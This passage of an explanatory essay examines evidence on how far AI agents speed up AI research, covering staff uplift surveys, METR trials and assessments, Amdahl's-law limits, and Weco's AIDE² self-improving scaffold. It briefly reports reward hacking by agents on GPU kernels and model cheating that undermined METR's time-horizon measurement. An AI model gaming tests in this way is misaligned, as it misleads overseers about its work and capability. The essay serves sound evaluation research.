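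It is also unclear how much human work a 26% share replaces. If a team used to do 100 units of work, Claude could have taken over 26 of them, or the people could still be doing all 100 while Claude leads another 35 that nobody would otherwise have done (35 ÷ 135 ≈ 26%). In the second case, the benefit depends largely on whether the additional work was worth doing.

We can't directly compare the 26% with Google DeepMind's finding of no significant end-to-end acceleration from Gemini 4 Argon. Claude could lead a quarter of a company's tasks without making the company's models improve much faster if the other tasks are the ones holding up progress.

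Anthropic has also surveyed staff on whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher. This question is more relevant to safety policy, but it measures gradual change poorly, because everyone could answer "no" even if a model could do 80% of a junior researcher's work. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the survey of model use it cited provided little evidence about overall risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. If none of 20 respondents thought that a model could replace a junior colleague, as many as about 15% of all staff might still think so.

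### Four meanings of "four times as productive"

Uplift, or how much more work people get done with AI help, is harder to measure than success on single tasks. A LessWrong discussion started by wunan quotes early figures from Anthropic, in which heavy users reported a median uplift of 2x and a mean of over 3x. The much higher mean suggests that a few people gave very high answers. Anthropic reported an uplift of about 4x for Claude Mythos Preview.

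In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research objects that Anthropic didn't explain what "4x more productive" meant, how it had worded the question or how seriously it took the answers. Redwood distinguishes four possible meanings of the phrase.

| Meaning | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Serial labour acceleration | How many times faster everyone would have to work, without AI, to be equally productive |
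| Parallel labour acceleration | How many times as many people, with similar skills, the company would need without AI |
| Current work acceleration | How many times longer last week's work would have taken without AI |
| Share of work done by AI | How much of the output came from AI, for example in lines of code |

One researcher can truthfully give very different answers to these questions. Suppose she works 40 hours with AI help, and the same work would have taken her 160 hours by hand. AI then makes her current work 4 times faster. But 100 of those 160 hours are for extra charts and side experiments she would have skipped without AI. If these were worth almost nothing, the rest would have taken her 60 hours by hand, so her serial labour acceleration is only about 1.5.

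Redwood guessed, with low confidence, that serial labour acceleration at Anthropic was about 1.55 overall and 1.75 for research engineering alone. It thought that reasonably informed Anthropic employees who had considered the matter in detail would give estimates closer to 1.5 than to 4. Redwood would expect fully automated AI research much sooner if the figure of 4 turned out to measure serial labour acceleration.

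Lines of code are an even less reliable guide. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's engineers shipped eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the real gain in productivity is unclear. If writing code took 30% of an engineer's week, and agents made that part eight times faster, the engineer's whole week of work would get done only

1 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3 ÷ 8) ≈ 1.36

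times as fast. OpenAI makes a similar point in its September report. It expects that as automation progresses, the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks.

OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. A team that would accept losing 40% of its people considers six people with these agents about as good as ten without them, which is a parallel labour acceleration of 1.67. This is a better question than asking for an uplift directly, because people may think harder about losing four colleagues than about an abstract multiple.

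Another OpenAI poll suggests a higher figure. In it, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer assisted by a 2024 model. Each of those 27 valued the agent more than one additional colleague, which implies an acceleration above 2. The two results may differ because a team can reassign its most important work when people leave, while a single researcher has to spend time directing an assistant. Neither result is close to the multiples that Anthropic's staff report.

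Spending is a rough measure of whether researchers find agents useful, though researchers have little reason to economise if their company doesn't charge them for usage. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October at list prices, which are presumably higher than OpenAI's real costs. That $2,400 is twice the cost of eight hours of an engineer's time at METR's rate of $150 an hour.

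### METR's randomised trials

A randomised trial can measure how AI affects developers' speed without relying on how productive they feel. METR ran one with experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for, then compared how long the two groups of tasks took. On average, the developers took about 20% longer when they could use AI.

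Agents have improved enormously since the first half of 2025, so that result no longer describes current tools. It is still good evidence against trusting self-reports, because people in the trial tended to overestimate how much AI had helped them. They were also working on codebases they knew well, where an assistant had the least to offer.

METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR does not trust the data. Many more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If those who benefit most stay away, the trial will underestimate the average benefit. For example, suppose AI halves working time for half of all developers and makes no difference to the others. The average saving is 25%, but if only the second group joins, the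 trial will measure no saving.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who signed up. Some developers were running several agents at once, which makes the time per task hard to define. A developer who supervises four agents for an hour and finishes four tasks could record either one hour or 15 minutes for each. Becker and colleagues consider the timings unreliable for these developers. This is a serious problem for future trials, because more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once by mid-October.

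### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR has since tried to measure acceleration for a whole company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, with access to internal benchmark scores, data on compute and about 15 interviews. According to findings quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, with a lot of uncertainty.

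Staff members' own estimates were much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that in informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them and because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

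A formula from Redwood helps to compare the 12 with the 1.9. Redwood assumes that two thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and one third from larger training runs, and that agents speed up only the first part. If serial labour acceleration is *L* and the compute for experiments stays the same, overall progress speeds up by a factor of

⅔ × *L*^0.55 + ⅓

The exponent is less than 1 because researchers who work faster still have to wait for experiments. An *L* of 1.55 gives a factor of about 1.2, an *L* of 4 gives about 1.75, and an *L* of 12 would give almost 3. If AI caused 80% of Anthropic's acceleration, it contributed a factor of about 1.72 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), which corresponds to an *L* of about 3.8.

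So METR's estimate fits a fourfold labour acceleration in October much better than a twelvefold one. The comparison is loose, however, because Redwood considers exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and these would put *L* between 2.8 and 11.5. The growth rate before October 2025 also included some help from AI, so the gain relative to having no AI would be larger.

The 1.9 figure depends on how METR did the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative methods, and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR also notes that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

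Outsiders can't settle these questions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speedup would help others go faster. He agrees that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but says it is hard to tell exactly how much.

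## Whether contained tasks predict closed-loop research ability

AI developers report on agents that work under people who choose the projects and correct mistakes. It is a much stronger claim that agents which match engineers on contained tasks could run closed-loop frontier AI research, in which the same system chooses the questions, runs the experiments, interprets the results and acts on them without human correction. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop, treats highly automated and dramatically faster AI R&D as possible, but records no consensus among the experts on how likely it is.

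### Why the skills might carry over

Contained tasks require many of the same skills as research. An agent that can repair a training program for a benchmark can also repair one for a project it chose itself. Scores have also risen on tests that different groups built for different purposes, covering Kaggle contests, GPU kernels and training recipes. That would be unlikely if models had only learned the quirks of each test.

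Some evidence suggests that judgement is improving too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites a comparison by Anthropic of research decisions made by Claude and by human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview beat the human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. But picking the better option at one decision point is a contained task, and a researcher also has to notice that there is a decision to make.

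Small contests can matter for large models. Muon, the optimiser from the NanoGPT speedrun, is now widely used. Part of frontier research also already consists of contained tasks. METR points out that some frontier work, such as making inference more efficient, takes few resources to verify, and that small training runs can serve as a first check on pretraining ideas.

Muon is good evidence about the speedrun but weak evidence about agents, because a person invented it and the agents in METR's runs mostly adjusted settings. An agent could become excellent at such adjustments without ever inventing a new optimiser.

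### What a contained task leaves out

Before an agent starts a contained task, someone has to choose the goal and write the scoring program, which can be most of the difficulty in research. METR looked for test problems with a clear metric, steady progress and results that are easy to verify, and acknowledges that simplifying AI R&D in this way could make agents look more useful than they are. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that capability benchmarks may not reflect how far companies have automated their research.

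Scale is another difference. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that better pretraining algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 a year at frontier scale. Over three years, these rates compound to factors of 3.4 and 15.6. Much of the progress at the frontier would therefore not show up on a small model, and an agent that keeps only what helps the small model could discard some of the best ideas.

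Benchmarks also leave out what a team has learned from its earlier experiments. This is partly a limitation of the tests rather than the agents, because a company could give an agent the records of those experiments. But agents may not use the records well. In the shadow evaluations, they didn't return even to their own ideas that they had rejected too quickly.

### How unautomated work limits speed

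Suppose agents are very good at some parts of research and no help with the rest. If *f* is the share of working time that agents speed up, and *s* is how many times faster they make it, the whole project gets faster by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ *s*)

Under Amdahl's law, from computing, the work that agents don't speed up limits how much faster a whole project can go. Suppose a 100-day project consists of 80 days of writing code and running experiments and 20 days of choosing experiments and interpreting them. If agents made the 80 days of work instantaneous, the project would still take 20 days, so research would run at most five times faster.

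| Share of work that agents speed up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 20 |

If agents help with 80% of the work, making them instantaneous rather than ten times as fast raises the overall speedup only from 3.6 to 5. Extending their help to 95% of the work, at ten times the speed, raises it from 3.6 to 6.9. Rising scores on tasks that agents already do well are therefore weaker evidence about the pace of research than a modest improvement on tasks they do badly.

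AI as Normal Technology uses this argument against forecasts of explosive progress, but grants that progress may be quick where success is easy to verify. It leaves open whether frontier progress requires open-ended research. If developers can make most of that progress by improving things they can measure, the agents' poor judgement will matter much less.

The formula also assumes that people keep organising the work in the same way. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration*, an essay on the forum GreaterWrong, argues that a laboratory can speed up its research without automating the whole process, so tests of autonomous research are a poor guide to how fast research is accelerating. In the 100-day project, the researcher might have agents run all twelve experiments instead of spending time choosing three. If that cuts her 20 days to 8, the limit rises from 5 to 12.5.

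This is a good reply about acceleration, but the reorganised project needs four times as many experiments. Running them is easy when each takes a minute but very expensive when each needs a thousand GPUs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 already went to experiments and other runs that did not directly produce a released model. The reply also doesn't support the claim that agents could work without people, since a person still reads the twelve results and decides what to do next.

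### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

One way to check whether automatic scores predict usefulness is to show the same work to the people who would use it. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) does this for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects. On this benchmark, an agent proposes a code change, and the project's tests determine whether it passes.

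Four maintainers of three of these projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI and 47 written by people, without being told which were which. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The projects had already accepted all 47 human changes, but the maintainers would have accepted only 68% of them, so METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68 to allow for this strictness.

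Suppose an agent's changes pass the tests on 50 out of 100 problems, and the maintainers would accept 17 of them. The adjusted acceptance rate is 17 ÷ 0.68 = 25%, half the automatic score. METR found a similar gap. On average, the maintainers' rate was 24 percentage points below the automatic one, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some had poor style, some broke other code, and others did not solve the problem.

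The maintainers' rate also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic score. The evidence for this is weak, because the difference isn't significant at the usual 5% level and shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, among models that were the best available when they came out.

METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer normally revises a change after review. Style also matters less in research code that a team will use for one experiment and then delete. Still, the result suggests that a 50% score should not be read as half of the work done. On the speedrun, too, METR thinks only about 70% of the best agents' contributions were good enough for the maintainer to merge.

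A more direct check would be to correlate models' benchmark scores with their success on a company's own research tasks, but no such correlation seems to have been published. It would also be easy to misread, because almost every measure of AI has risen since 2024. If benchmark scores go from 20 to 40 to 60 over three generations of models, and internal success goes from 10% to 20% to 30%, the two correlate perfectly, but each also correlates perfectly with the date. A useful comparison would test whether a model that scores unusually well for its release date also does unusually well on internal tasks.

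### AIDE²: agents that improve research agents

Among public experiments of this kind, Weco AI's AIDE² comes closest to a closed loop. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had one agent rewrite another's scaffold code without changing the language models.

The system has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent works on tasks in machine learning, competitive programming and scaffold design, and tries to raise a score it can see. In the outer loop, another agent reads the research agent's code and results and proposes a rewrite. The system then runs the rewritten agent on the same tasks and grades its solutions on hidden data. If the average grade beats the best so far, the new version becomes the starting point for the next rewrite.

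The research agent began as AIDE₀, a pared-down version of the AIDE scaffold. The outer loop could rewrite how the agent searched, what it kept in memory, and how it chose its final answer. Srikanth and colleagues fixed everything else: the tasks, the hidden grading, the dollar budget for each task, and the rule for accepting rewrites. Gemini 3 Flash powered every research agent, and Claude Opus 4.7 powered the outer loop.

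They also kept the same outer agent throughout, AIDE_human, which Weco's staff had developed as a product over two years. The agent being improved did not write any of the rewrites itself, so the main run did not test whether a better agent makes better improvements.

In eight days without human direction, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for AIDE_human on the same tasks. In two more runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites. The accepted rewrites in the main run added about 0.011 each on average, and Srikanth and colleagues regard differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as small compared with the noise, so some of the seven may have been accepted by chance.

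Tests on new tasks are better evidence, because no rewrites were selected for their results on those tasks. The numbers after ± are standard errors, and AIDE₄₇ and AIDE₈₅ are the versions accepted at steps 47 and 85.

| Agent | ALE-Bench (programming contests) | MLE-bench Lite (percentile as a fraction) | FML-bench (average improvement) | WeatherBench 2 (gain in forecast skill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
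| AIDE₀ | 1,536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0% ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| AIDE₄₇ | 1,713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7% ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| AIDE₈₅ | 1,790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9% ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| AIDE_human | 1,511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6% ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The gains over AIDE₀ clearly carried over, including to weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the selection tasks. The weather forecasting result comes from a single task with three runs per agent, however.

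AIDE₈₅'s results are less impressive when compared with AIDE_human's. Its lead is about one standard error on MLE-bench and even smaller on FML-bench. It won by a wide margin on ALE-Bench, but AIDE_human was a weak baseline there because it did no better than the pared-down AIDE₀.

The accepted changes were mostly sensible engineering. AIDE₀ always worked on its highest-scoring program, while AIDE₈₅ rotated among five styles of solution and periodically tried a different style on the best program. AIDE₀ put its full history into every prompt, which sometimes exceeded the model's context window. AIDE₈₅ used a short summary instead, and by the end of a run its prompts were about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks. The original AIDE already used summaries, so part of this gain came from restoring a feature that AIDE₀ lacked.

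The improved scaffold also helped other models, though unevenly. With a $20 budget, Gemini 3 Flash in AIDE₈₅ scored 1,858 on ALE-Bench, slightly above the much stronger Claude Fable 5 in AIDE₀ (1,796). On MLE-bench, Fable 5 did about equally well in both scaffolds.

Srikanth and colleagues also report less reward hacking. On GPU kernels, a type of task not in the selection set, the rate fell from 55% for AIDE₀ to 32% for AIDE₈₅, compared with 39% for AIDE_human. There were only 38 cases, so the difference between 39% and 32% is three cases. The measure is also broad, because it counts any kernel that looks faster in isolation but crashes in a real training program or loses more than half of its speedup there. An agent could write such a kernel by mistake.

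To test whether the loop could speed itself up, Srikanth and colleagues had AIDE₄₇ run the outer loop and compared it with AIDE_human. Each ran three times for 50 steps from the same starting point. The average final grades were 0.780 for AIDE₄₇ and 0.782 for AIDE_human. AIDE₄₇ got near its final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for AIDE_human, but they call the result inconclusive because they could afford only three runs of each.

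AIDE² is good evidence that agents can improve a scaffold without step-by-step direction, and that the improvements extend beyond the tasks used to select them. But every new task came with a score to raise. People also chose what to improve, which tasks should represent AI research, and when a rewrite counted as better. The experiment didn't test whether an agent could make those choices, and the loop never trained a better language model.

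### Three assessments of how close automation is

METR concluded in its June report that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI R&D. Cheating had made the model's time horizon too uncertain to use, so METR relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. These suggested that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and R&D. For the same reason, METR judged that the model did not meet the Critical threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) puts all three models in the GPT-5.6 family below the High threshold, which is lower than Critical.

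METR's conclusion is plausible, but the argument depends on knowing that the earlier models could not automate research either. The argument would be much less useful for a model clearly ahead of the others, because benchmark scores alone could show that the model was unusually capable but not whether it could replace a research team.

Anthropic's criterion is a twofold acceleration of AI progress, which a model could meet while people still do part of the work. For its February risk report, the company relied on internal research tests, a staff survey and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that much of this evidence was not public. METR's own October estimates, which attribute 80% of the total speedup to AI, imply that AI had made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. Applying the same share to the confidence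 interval for the total speedup gives a range of 1.4 to 2.4, so it is hard to say with any confidence whether Anthropic had met its criterion.

Cunningham and colleagues ask a different question: whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more researchers or more computing power. Better models help to find better algorithms, and better algorithms produce better models. The loop sustains an acceleration if

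(return to research) × (gain in research effort from better AI) × (gain in AI from better algorithms) > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity grows when another grows by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. For the last term, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and estimate that a 1% improvement in algorithms adds about 0.065 points. On their scale for AI capability this is an elasticity of 6.5, so the middle term has to exceed

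1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15

In other words, each additional point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was still uncertain. If AI now makes Anthropic's researchers four times as productive, the gain per point is

4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9%

This is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. With Redwood's guess of 1.55, the gain would be under 3% per point. At 9%, a one-point improvement from outside the loop would eventually produce about 0.56 more points, then 0.32 and so on, for a total of 2.3 including the first point. The loop would speed up progress, but its effect would fade without new researchers or chips.

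But an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. Suppose, hypothetically, that productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four. The average gain per point would still be 9%, but each of the last four points would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect that the gain per point is rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

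The calculation also has the same problem as contained tasks, because the index consists of benchmarks. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to optimise algorithms, from broad ones, which matter for the wider economy. They think an acceleration in narrow capabilities is more likely in the near term, but it could be temporary. For example, if a kernel already runs at 50% of the chip's maximum speed, no agent can make it more than twice as fast, and progress then depends on parts of the work where agents may be much less useful. Full automation would not guarantee an acceleration either, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than agents' ability to find them.

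### A more predictive test

Epoch AI compared its agents with SDPO, which people had picked because it worked. A better test would start with questions from unpublished projects, chosen before anyone knows whether the projects will succeed. Some of these questions would have no good answer, so the test could show whether agents and people recognise this.

Human teams should work on the same questions with the same deadline, compute and money. Some could work without AI and others with it. Comparing agents with the first group would measure what agents can do alone, and comparing them with the second would show whether people still add anything. Some questions should require a final run on a larger model that the budget covers only once, so that teams can't replace judgement with hundreds of trials.

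Outside experts should then review all the papers without knowing who wrote them. They also need the code and logs, because many faults don't show in the paper. An editor could put everything into a common format. At the end, the reviewers could guess the source of each paper, and if they guess right most of the time, the review wasn't really blind.

To test closed-loop research, each team should also do a second project that builds on its first and that it chooses without help. An agent that misread its first results would then carry that mistake into its second project, as a research group would.

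Such a test would be expensive. If reviewers accept half of the human papers and a quarter of the agents', the organisers need about 58 papers from each side for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For each question, two people working six eight-hour days at $150 an hour cost $14,400, and 3,000 GPU-hours for each side cost about $21,000 in total. The total for 58 questions is roughly $2 million, before model usage, reviewers and the second project. Grading the papers in detail, instead of only accepting or rejecting them, would reduce the number of questions needed.

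The organisers should run the same agents on contained tasks beforehand and publish a prediction of how they will rank. With eight agents, the correlation between the two sets of scores would have to be at least about 0.7 to be distinguishable from chance. Several of the agents should also be about the same age, because otherwise the contained scores might predict only that newer models are better.
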